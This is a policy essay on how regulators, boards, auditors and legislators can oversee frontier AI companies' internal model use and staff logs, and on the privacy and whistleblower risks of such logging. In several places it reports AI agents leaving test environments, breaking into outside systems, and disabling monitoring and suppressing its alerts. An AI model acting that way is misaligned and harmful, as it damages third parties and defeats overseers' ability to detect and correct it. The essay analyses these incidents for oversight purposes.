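The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Companies that do not sign must show compliance by other means. Delaney and colleagues quote the passages closest to staff use. Measure 7.1 requires signatories to tell the EU's AI Office "how the model has been used and is expected to be used", including in developing or overseeing other models. Measure 7.3 also requires "a description of all security mitigations implemented". Appendix 4.4 requires companies to "protect against insider threats", and its examples are theft and sabotage by models themselves.

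A company might satisfy the first two with a few paragraphs of text. It could describe its use accurately without a log to support the description, but it would then find the description hard to defend if challenged.

Refusing the Commission is much riskier than refusing either state. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 101 of the AI Act allows these fines when a provider ignores a formal request for documents or answers with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million.

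The Commission may soon use these powers. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had left their test environments and broken into other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission might also have trouble demanding logs of what researchers did with a model before its release.

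### Where the laws leave gaps

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, by Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, compared these laws and a federal bill in January 2026. It found that all of them could let internal systems escape oversight, partly because lawmakers had borrowed from product regulation, which applies once a product reaches the market.

Both states require a company to review its safeguards before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines the word. It could refer to the number of staff, the number of queries or how much the company relies on the answers. In the EU, the detailed report on a model is due when the company places the model on the market. For a model that is never released, regulators mainly receive the company's general safety framework. Kwon and Casper think the Act can still apply to most internal models, because it also covers systems that a company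 puts into service for its own use, but the courts have not tested this.

Internal models also change faster than the reports about them. In the paper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then fine-tunes it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the system may be able to do much more, but if the company regards each change as minor, it need not disclose anything before the next quarterly summary. Access could also change between reports. A company could report 120 people with helpful-only access in January, allow 400 in February and return to 120 before the next summary.

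The most serious gap is that neither state law provides a way to verify what a company submits. Outsiders can study a released product through users' complaints and researchers' tests, but they have almost no such evidence about an internal model. A regulator with the power to request more information still has to know what to ask about. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it arrives.

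Events since January support this analysis. The investigations of OpenAI followed an attack on another company, which had its own reasons to disclose it. If an employee quietly used an internal model to design a weapon, no similar disclosure would prompt a regulator to investigate.

### A reporting template, and why part of it is confidential

Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide partly to address what these laws leave open. They propose a single report that would satisfy California, New York and the EU, and they acknowledge that much of it goes beyond the legal minimum. Under their proposal, a company would argue that a model is safe to use internally by showing that insiders lack the means, the motive or the opportunity to do serious harm with it.

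The company would report its staff controls under the heading "opportunity". It would state who may query a model, who may fine-tune it and who can reach its weights, including the weights of retired models that are still dangerous, and roughly how many people have each kind of access. It would give a separate number for versions with reduced safety filters. It would also report whether it logs all interactions, whether software searches those logs for unusual behaviour, and which sensitive operations several people must authorise. Finally, it would list known breaches of security rules by staff, whether or not anyone meant harm.

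If new facts substantially undermine the argument, the company would have 14 days to submit a full update. Reports would have to include the best counterarguments to their conclusions and explain any omissions, so that a regulator could tell whether they were deliberate.

All the material on insiders would go into the confidential annex, to avoid helping an insider get around the controls. Delaney and colleagues point out that companies rarely publish penetration test results for the same reason. California and New York already allow this secrecy by exempting internal-use summaries from their public-records laws.

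Nobody outside the company and the regulator would see the annex, so outsiders could not compare one developer with another or notice an implausible claim. Most employees would not see it either, although they are the most likely to know that a statement in it is false. Delaney and colleagues admit that reporting is only as useful as the regulator's ability to assess what it receives, and the state offices are new to this work.

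Much of the annex describes results and not methods, however, and a company could publish some of those without helping an attacker. For the company of 3,000, the split might look like this:

| Subject | Confidential annex | Public summary |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only access | 120 people eligible, with their teams and projects | 120 people eligible |
| Fine-tuning of unreleased models | 150 people, and the clusters they use | 150 people |
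| Logging | Which routes have no log, and why | The logs cover 97% of computing time |
| Two-person approval | Requests, refusals and bypasses for each type of action | Nine emergency bypasses this quarter |
| Tests by simulated insiders | How each tester got in | Three of 20 attempts succeeded |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The public column would embarrass the company a little, which is part of its value. An insider who read it would learn that gaps exist but not where they are.

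### What a board can demand

A board has authority over the chief executive, which no regulator has. It can order the company to keep logs, ask to see them and dismiss an executive who refuses. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and section 220 of Delaware's corporation law also lets an individual director examine the company's books and records for a purpose related to the director's job, and go to court if the company refuses. A judge might have to decide whether millions of transcripts count as books and records.

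Directors seldom have the time or skill to read logs, so most large companies have an internal audit team that does such work for the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe a team whose head, the chief audit executive, would report directly to the board and stay separate from the product and safety teams. The EU's code gives companies a reason to create such a team, because it requires signatories to make somebody responsible for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in 2025 that any internal or outside check on frontier developers covered the organisation's own controls as well as particular models and security certificates.

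Their paper distinguishes audits of a model's behaviour, of the systems around it and of the company's decision-making. Access rules and logs are part of the systems around the model. An auditor would test in live use whether the log captures the right interactions, whether an alert reaches someone who can act on it, and whether that person can cut off access. Ordinary IT auditors already know how to do most of this. Checking only the board's procedures would be cheaper but could be badly misleading. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies in 2017 but failed to patch known flaws that attackers then exploited.

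How often to audit depends on how quickly the findings go out of date. Companies usually review high-risk areas once a year. If a fault like the one that turned off the filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms could begin at any time, an annual audit that tested every route to a model would find it after six months on average, and a quarterly one after about six weeks. Full audits take weeks of staff time, so few companies could sustain them every quarter. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent audits after serious incidents, quick reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected problems, and automated checks that run continuously. Automated checks suit logging well because a program can test every route each night.

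Choosing auditors means balancing independence against security. Employees can see the most sensitive records without sending them outside the company, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. Someone who helped design the logging system last year should not audit it this year. An outside firm looks more independent, unless it also hopes to sell the company consulting work. Gomez and colleagues favour combining the two, with a permanent chief audit executive who brings in specialists. Access to the most secret records could then be limited to the executive, while the specialists rely on the company's checked answers to their questions.

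That arrangement protects secrets, but it leaves one employee as the only auditor who has seen the chief executive's sessions. A company that adopts it should probably let only the board appoint, pay or dismiss that employee.

Anthropic also has the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company seldom needs the Trust's approval for decisions about models, so the Trust's most obvious way to seek an outside review is through the directors it elects. They could press the board to commission a review of the staff logs and to give the reviewers everything, including the executives' sessions. This works only if those directors are willing to oppose the chief executive and either hold enough votes or can persuade their colleagues.

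### Outside evaluators who depend on an invitation

An invited evaluator can see a lot of evidence that may never reach the public. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, on how much AI had sped up the company's research. Anthropic gave METR internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

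The reason is plausible, and a reader still learns more from METR's conclusion than from Anthropic's unsupported word, but cannot check the reasoning behind it. Redactions would be even easier to justify in an assessment of staff controls, because almost any detail about them could help a malicious insider. One remedy is to let a second party, such as a regulator, read the unredacted version and state publicly whether the redactions change its meaning.

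The embedded evaluators Amodei wants would see more than METR does from outside the company. They might hear colleagues complain that a certain cluster has no logging, which no questionnaire would reveal. They resemble the nuclear inspectors in Kwon and Casper's comparison, but those inspectors have a legal right to be at the plant. An evaluator who is there by agreement can be thorough only as long as the company is content with the arrangement. Legislation could change this by letting evaluators see any log they ask for, including those of executives, and by requiring the company to explain to a regulator why it ended an evaluator's access.

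### A demand without compulsion

Members of Congress can ask a company for its logs, but a single member cannot make it hand them over. On 10 August 2026, Representative Greg Casar and other members wrote to Anthropic about the incidents in which its models had broken into outside systems, asking for the logs and for answers to a list of questions. Anthropic replied on 24 August. In a second letter, on 2 September, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient because the company had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions.

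Several of the unanswered questions were about record-keeping. Casar wanted to know whether anyone had collected network logs from the test environments, who was responsible for reviewing them, and when staff had to report an incident to the company's leaders or the government. Anthropic had assured the members that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar replied that no outsider could evaluate that claim without the logs.

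Casar's letter set a deadline of 15 September but no penalty for missing it. A congressional committee can issue a subpoena, a legally enforceable demand, but only with the support of its chair or a majority. The letter gives only one side of the exchange, and Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold transcripts of its models attacking real companies, though it could have offered to show them privately. The letter did put the list of unanswered questions on the public record.

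California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was in a stronger position with OpenAI. His office served the company with an investigative subpoena on 30 September and sued it on 16 November. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 publicly. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) notes that the complaint also cites OpenAI's own report that agents used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified, and that it had published detailed technical and independent reports.

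No court has ruled on these allegations, and the two numbers may be based on different definitions of an incident. Still, an investigator who can compel answers apparently heard of about three times as many incidents as the public did.

The lawsuit relies on California's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not on SB 53's duties for AI developers. The unfair competition law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted one violation per incident for each of the two OpenAI entities, 80 incidents would cost $400,000, a trivial sum for such a company. A court could count violations in other ways, though. The other remedies are a bigger threat. Bonta wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged practices, and wants a judge to order changes to them, which could include keeping particular logs.

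### Bills in Congress

Federal law could replace some of these state duties. The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would require large frontier AI developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Mandatory audits would give an outside auditor the legal basis that METR lacks, but their value for enforcing record-keeping would depend on whether they covered staff access and logs.

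The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, according to a summary in PolicyRisk's *HR9925*. Under an emergency power described in the same summary, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or limit even the internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company would need good access controls to carry out such an order, and checking that it had complied would require logs.

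Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in committee. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

An older proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that its main penalty is a ban on deployment, which the act defines as giving outsiders access. That ban would have little effect on a company that let only its own staff use its best model.

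### Comparing the enforcers

| Enforcer | Independence from the chief executive | Access to records | Skill | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Moderate, if only the board can dismiss them | Potentially complete | Good knowledge of the company's systems | None, but they report to the board |
| Board of directors | Varies with who chose the directors | A legal right to inspect | Usually little technical skill | Can dismiss the chief executive |
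| Invited evaluators | High, but the company can end the arrangement | Whatever the company grants | High | Publication, subject to redactions |
| California and New York | High | Summaries and incident reports, or a subpoena in an investigation | Still developing | Up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York, and court orders |
| European Commission | High | Can demand documents and evaluate models | Still developing | Up to 3% of turnover, and limits on sales |
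| A member of Congress | High | Whatever the company volunteers | Varies | Publicity |

*The ratings of independence and skill are judgements.*

Most of the enforcers with the best access to the logs cannot impose penalties, and those with that power see little of the logs until something has visibly gone wrong. A regulator who held copies of the log's root hashes could at least tell whether a company had rewritten its records before handing them over, but would still need a reason to request the records.

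A company could connect the two groups today, without a new law. Its published framework could promise internal auditors and invited evaluators access to any staff log, including the chief executive's, and commit the company to telling the state regulator within three days if it refuses them. California already penalises companies that break their own frameworks, and New York will from January, so concealing a refusal would itself be a violation. An auditor who was refused could report it to the Attorney General.

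## Employee privacy and the legal limits on logging staff

An auditor who can open any staff log can read what thousands of employees typed, most of which has nothing to do with misuse. A door record shows only when an engineer entered the server room, but her prompts might include an angry draft of an email she never sent, a letter from her doctor that she wanted explained, or a question about how to complain about her manager. She might also have asked what would happen if she spoke to a lawyer or a journalist. People probably write more freely to a model than to a colleague because nobody seems to be reading.

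If an employee lets an AI agent sort her inbox, its transcript will also contain messages from people who never used the model, including colleagues, job applicants and perhaps her family.

Staff can even lose a legal protection when their employer tells them about a log. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development* (2011), a California appeal court ruled that an employee's emails to her lawyer were not confidential, because she had sent them from a work account after her employer warned that it might monitor such accounts. A court might take the same view if an employee used her employer's model to draft a letter to a lawyer.

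### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs personal data in the European Union, and the UK kept its own version after leaving. Both let employers monitor staff only for a stated purpose and on one of a few legal grounds, called lawful bases. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, by the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains that consent is usually not a valid basis, because employees can rarely refuse their employer freely. A legal duty to keep logs would be a firmer basis, but the AI laws described earlier impose none.

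A frontier developer would therefore most likely rely on its "legitimate interests", which involves three tests: it must have a legitimate reason to monitor, the monitoring must be necessary for that reason, and the employees' interests must not override it. Necessity is probably the hardest to satisfy, because the company must choose the least intrusive method that works. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a basis for certain recognised interests, including the detection of crime, that does not require the third test. That basis might support an investigation of a named suspect, but it is poorly suited to routine recording of a whole workforce.

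Prompts about health, politics or union membership count as special category data. The company needs a further legal ground for recording them, even if it is likely to record them only by accident. It must also write an impact assessment before any high-risk monitoring, and the ICO expects it to seek the views of staff or their representatives. The maximum fine in the UK is £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

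European courts also apply the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The leading case concerned Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian sales engineer. His employer had asked him to open a Yahoo Messenger account for customers and had banned private use of its computers. In July 2007, it recorded his messages for about a week, including intimate ones to his fiancée and brother, and then dismissed him. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017), the judges ruled eleven to six that Romania had violated his rights. *Barbulescu v Romania* (2017), a law journal's report, notes that it was the court's first case about a private employer monitoring an employee's electronic communications.

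The judgment tells national courts what to examine in such cases:

- whether the employer gave notice before the monitoring began;
- how much it monitored, and whether it read messages or only recorded that someone had sent them;
- whether it had a legitimate reason, which has to be weightier for reading messages;
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked;
- what the employer did with the results;
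- what safeguards the employee had.

Bărbulescu's employer could not rely solely on its ban on private use. The court held that an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life at work to zero.

In Germany, employees at any site with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires the council's agreement before an employer introduces technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If the council and the employer cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The EU's Court of Justice held in *K GmbH* in December 2024 that agreements between employers and works councils must still comply with the GDPR.

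A works council could insist on a binding promise not to search prompts for complaints about management, and the chief executive could not withdraw that promise without the council's agreement. But senior executives fall outside the council's remit, so it could not use the same agreement to require the company to log their use of the models.

### A researcher in London

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Anthropic and OpenAI have offices there. Suppose the example company of 3,000 also employs a researcher in London, keeps the full text of her prompts to an unreleased model for a year, and has another AI check all of them for signs of misuse.

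| Feature | How easy it is to justify | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Recording who used the model, when and under which grant | Easy | Ordinary security record |
| Storing her prompts to the unreleased model | Fairly easy | Access records cannot reveal a harmful question |
| Storing her prompts to every AI tool at work | Hard | Little added security for much more private text |
| Having an AI look for listed kinds of misuse | Fairly easy | Narrow purpose, and few people read the text |
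| Having an AI rate her mood, loyalty or productivity | Very hard | Unrelated to the stated purpose |
| Keeping all the text for a year | Uncertain | The company must explain why it needs a year |
| Dismissing her because of an AI's alert alone | Very hard | No human judgement |
| Using her prompts in a performance review | Hard | New purpose |
| Doing any of this secretly | Very hard | Lawful only in exceptional cases |

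*The ratings are judgements, based mainly on the ICO's guidance.*

Access records have a close precedent in the ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, which describes an employer that uses swipe cards to record who enters a server room. The employer can identify who was there if equipment goes missing, but it does not use the entry times to judge anyone's performance.

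Storing the text of queries requires more justification. The guidance makes it hard to justify reading messages if records of network traffic would serve the same purpose. Traffic records are often not enough at an AI company, because a researcher testing whether a model refuses to help make a nerve agent and a researcher who wants to make one may send queries of the same length, at the same hour, to the same model. The company can still use access records to narrow what it reads. In one of the ICO's examples, a recruitment agency that suspects staff of passing secrets to a competitor checks itemised call records before deciding whose calls to monitor further.

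Keeping logs for a year is harder to defend. The ICO tells employers not to retain monitoring data just in case they find a use for it later. That conflicts with one of the best security arguments for long retention, that future monitors may catch misuse that today's miss. The company would do better to cite evidence of how long faults go unnoticed. Anthropic's filters were off on its contractor platforms for eleven months, and a 30-day log would have lost most of the transcripts the company later searched. This argument is strongest for dangerous models, so an employer might keep text from sessions with helpful-only models for a year, other text for 90 days, and access records for longer.

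UK law on what the AI reader may trigger changed on 5 February 2026, when a right to challenge significant decisions made entirely by machine replaced a general ban on them, according to the ICO's *What is ADM and why are we focusing on it in recruitment*. Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM* says that stricter rules remain where the decision involves special category data. A year of prompts may well mention the researcher's health, so it is safer to have a person decide. The ICO's *What do we need to do if we use monitoring tools* says that this person needs the authority and competence to overrule the system and should not routinely follow its recommendation. Pausing her access for an afternoon while someone checks an alert is probably not a significant decision, but dismissing her certainly would be.

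She can also ask for a copy of her data. The company averages about 6,700 sessions a month for each employee and her agents, so a request for a full year could cover 80,000 sessions. Some of those would contain colleagues' private messages, which the company might have to remove. She can object to the monitoring for reasons specific to her situation, but the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds.

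*The Investigatory Powers (Interception by Businesses etc. for Monitoring and Record-keeping Purposes) Regulations 2018* let a business intercept communications on its own system to detect crime or unauthorised use, among other purposes. The business must make all reasonable efforts to tell users that it may do so. It is debatable whether a company that logs employees' prompts to its own model is intercepting them, but a clear notice would satisfy both this rule and the GDPR's duty to inform employees.

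### Weaker limits in the United States

The same company could monitor its American staff far more extensively, because the United States has few federal limits on workplace monitoring, as eWeek's *Meta to Track Employee Keystrokes, Mouse Movements for AI Training* notes. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 bans wiretapping unless one party to the communication consents. It also has exceptions for equipment used in the ordinary course of business and for service providers protecting their property. A developer that logs prompts to its own model is arguably a party to the communication, as the recipient, and employees who sign a notice about the logging would usually be giving consent too.

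Section 52-c of New York's Civil Rights Law, in force since May 2022, requires employers that monitor phone, email or internet use to tell new staff in writing, get an acknowledgement and post the notice where staff can see it. Fines run from $500 for a first offence to $3,000 for a third. The section does not limit how long employers keep the records or how they use them.

California's law is closer to Europe's. Since January 2023, its Consumer Privacy Act has covered employees of large companies. They can ask to see, correct or delete their data, though a company can refuse to delete what it needs for security. The company must also disclose how long it keeps each kind of data, or how it decides how long to keep it, and collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate. Regulations that took effect in January 2026 add duties for companies that use automated systems to make significant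 decisions about staff, such as suspending or dismissing them. Companies already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The duties apply only if the system replaces or substantially replaces human judgement, so a company whose staff properly review each alert would avoid them.

Federal labour law protects employees, other than supervisors and managers, who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. An employer may not spy on that activity or give the impression of spying, so searching the logs for staff who were drafting a petition could break the law. It is unclear how far the law covers complaints about AI safety that have little to do with working conditions. In a 2022 memo, the general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board proposed a broader test that would presume intrusive monitoring unlawful if it discouraged protected activity,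 but the acting general counsel withdrew the memo in February 2025. *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses' Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) reported in July that state legislatures have been trying to respond to AI-driven surveillance of workers.

### What monitoring does to staff

*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) is the best summary of the research. It combined 94 samples covering 23,461 workers and found that monitoring had almost no correlation with performance (−0.01) and a small one with stress (0.11). On this scale, 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If half of a workforce were monitored and stress followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.11 would mean that a random monitored worker was more stressed than a random unmonitored one about 56% of the time.

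Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) pooled 70 samples and found similar results for performance and stress. They also found slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more counterproductive behaviour at work (0.09), such as breaking rules. The two analyses draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent analyses would be.

These studies mostly concern employers who track how fast or how well people work. A security log has a different aim, so the lack of any performance gain is not an argument against it. The result on counterproductive behaviour is more relevant, because it suggests that monitoring does not make staff behave better in general. But employers may monitor most where they already have trouble, and an average over ordinary rule-breaking is weak evidence of whether a log deters one researcher from stealing a model's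 answers.

How a company monitors its staff seems to affect morale. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (2020), an earlier version of their 2023 analysis, Ravid and colleagues found that staff had more positive attitudes when monitoring was more transparent and less invasive. In the 2023 version, however, stress rose whatever form the monitoring took. A frontier developer could therefore expect openness to reduce resentment but perhaps not anxiety.

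Monitoring might also hurt recruitment. In a survey the ICO released in October 2023, 70% of people said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive, and fewer than one in five would feel comfortable taking a new job if they knew they would be monitored (Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, *UK: ICO releases guidance on employee monitoring*). Applicants to a frontier developer may expect tight security, as applicants to a bank do. Still, *The underlying approach was to shift people's jobs toward the tasks* (Cawley, 2026) reported Anthropic's own view that leaders who push AI can make workers feel watched.

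### Meta's tracking programme

The largest known dispute over logging staff in 2026 was at Meta. *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026) reports that in April the company told US staff that software on their work computers would log every click and keystroke and take periodic screenshots. The program, called the Model Capability Initiative, was meant to teach AI agents how people use computers. The tool collected data from more than 200 apps and websites, according to Allwork.Space's *Meta's AI click tracking tool collects more employee data than initially disclosed* (2026), and staff could not opt out.

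More than 1,800 Meta employees signed a petition against the company's programme to turn their activity into AI data, partly because it might capture passwords, immigration documents and card details. In June, Meta let staff pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes at a time, which opponents called inadequate. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta later suspended the programme and said that taking part would be optional if it returned.

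Along with the petition, an engineer's discovery that people across the company could open the collected data led to the suspension. *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (Stan, 2026) lists private conversations, performance data and transcriptions among the exposed material. Meta had promised safeguards for sensitive content and said that it would not use the data to assess performance (Hoodline, 2026), but neither promise restricted who could open the files.

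Staff anger at Meta's tracking programme is weak evidence of how staff would receive a narrower security log. The programme collected far more than a log of prompts would, and its purpose made some staff fear for their jobs. *Fear and anger brew inside Meta amid AI frenzy* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that Meta had also just cut about 8,000 jobs, so the anger was not only about tracking.

If everyone at the company could read a log of helpful-only sessions, the log would expose dangerous answers as well as private ones. Meta said that the tool ran only on US machines, but The Next Web (2026) reports that it captured emails and chats with European colleagues, whom the GDPR protects. The London researcher's messages could end up in an American colleague's transcript in the same way, so a company that applies looser rules to its US logs may break European law without monitoring a European employee's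 computer.

### Using logs to find critics

The people most able to search a log are often the people it is meant to restrain. A chief executive who misuses a model has a reason to find out which employee noticed, and could use a full record of what everyone typed to identify that person.

OpenAI reportedly already has a tool that could help with such a search. *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, Palazzolo's report for The Information, cites one person with knowledge of the practice. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, security staff give the text of a news article about internal matters to a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' emails and Slack messages. It finds files or channels containing the published information and shows who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has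 caught anyone this way. A company has good reasons to look for someone who leaks trade secrets, but the same search would also find someone who had told a reporter about a safety failure.

Logged prompts would make the search for a leaker more precise. Suppose a newspaper prints a memo that 200 people could open. Access records identify those 200. Checking their prompts for questions about whistleblower law, or about removing a name from a document, might narrow the list to three people.

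Finding the source of a leak in the logs is much easier than finding misuse among 20 million sessions, because the search starts with the leaked text and a date. A company could therefore use its logs to identify its critics more easily than it could identify the people they criticise.

Many whistleblowers begin as worried employees who are not sure whether what they saw was illegal, and asking the model they use at work is a natural first step. A more careful source would use her own phone, but she would still have to open the evidence, which leaves a record whatever device she uses afterwards.

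Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees could lose their vested shares under their exit agreements if they criticised the company. OpenAI then dropped those terms. UK law treats dismissal for a protected disclosure as automatically unfair, and the EU's whistleblower directive requires an employer that punishes a whistleblower to prove that it had another reason. California's AI law has similar protection for some staff. An employee who suffers retaliation may struggle to use these laws if she cannot show that anyone searched the logs for her.

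### Testing the protections

Sealing the transcripts would do the most to protect staff. The gateway could encrypt each one so that opening it takes two keys. The company would hold one key. The other would go to an outsider whom the chief executive cannot instruct, such as an accounting firm or a trustee whom staff helped to choose. In the example company, an AI monitor flagged 480 of the 4,800 helpful-only sessions in one month, so no person would need to open the other 4,320.

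The monitor is the weak point because it has to read each prompt before the gateway seals it. Someone could change its instructions so that it flags every mention of a journalist, so changes to those instructions should also need the outsider's approval. The access records also remain unsealed, and those alone might identify a source if few people had opened the leaked file.

Purpose limits have legal force in Europe. The ICO allows an employer to change the purpose of its monitoring only if the new purpose is compatible with the old one, staff consent, or the employer has a clear legal obligation or function. But a leader using the log to find the source of a leak would call the search a security investigation, which matches the log's original purpose. The ICO's safeguards for secret monitoring offer little help here because they let senior management authorise it.

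A stricter policy would list searches that the company may never run, such as searches for contact with regulators, lawyers or union representatives. Searches for contact with journalists are harder to rule out, because an employee might send a journalist evidence of wrongdoing or instructions for a weapon. The outside key holder could decide whether a particular investigation is justified. In the United States, employees might have little ability to enforce such a policy unless the company wrote it into their contracts.

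If the company logs what its reviewers read, it could also notify an employee within 90 days that someone had read her sessions, unless the outsider agreed to a delay for a live investigation. If the company later dismissed her, she could use the notice as evidence in a court or tribunal. The notice would not prevent the first improper search. It also would not catch someone who copied the whole log and searched the copy elsewhere, so bulk copying should require both keys.

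Logging executives on the same terms as other staff is easy to justify under the GDPR's necessity test, because people with wide access can do the most damage. But an engineer still cannot have the chief executive's prompts searched, even though the chief executive can order a search of the engineer's. Unless a director or an outside auditor can open executives' sessions without the executives' permission, equal logging mainly gives leaders more information about their staff.

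The simplest protection is to keep private matters out of the log. The ICO suggests that employers consider leaving some communications unmonitored, such as emails to union representatives. A developer could do the same for its whistleblowing channel and for messages to lawyers and doctors. It could also give each employee a private account on the public version of its model, with the same privacy terms that customers get. This would add almost no risk of misuse, since anyone can sign up for the same service. The company could still log all use of unreleased and helpful-only models.

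An employee who distrusts her employer may not believe that the account is private, though she could use a competitor's model instead. She could not safely paste a confidential document into either and ask whether it shows a crime, because doing so might break company rules. To ask that safely, she needs a lawyer or an independent director she can speak to without going through the gateway.
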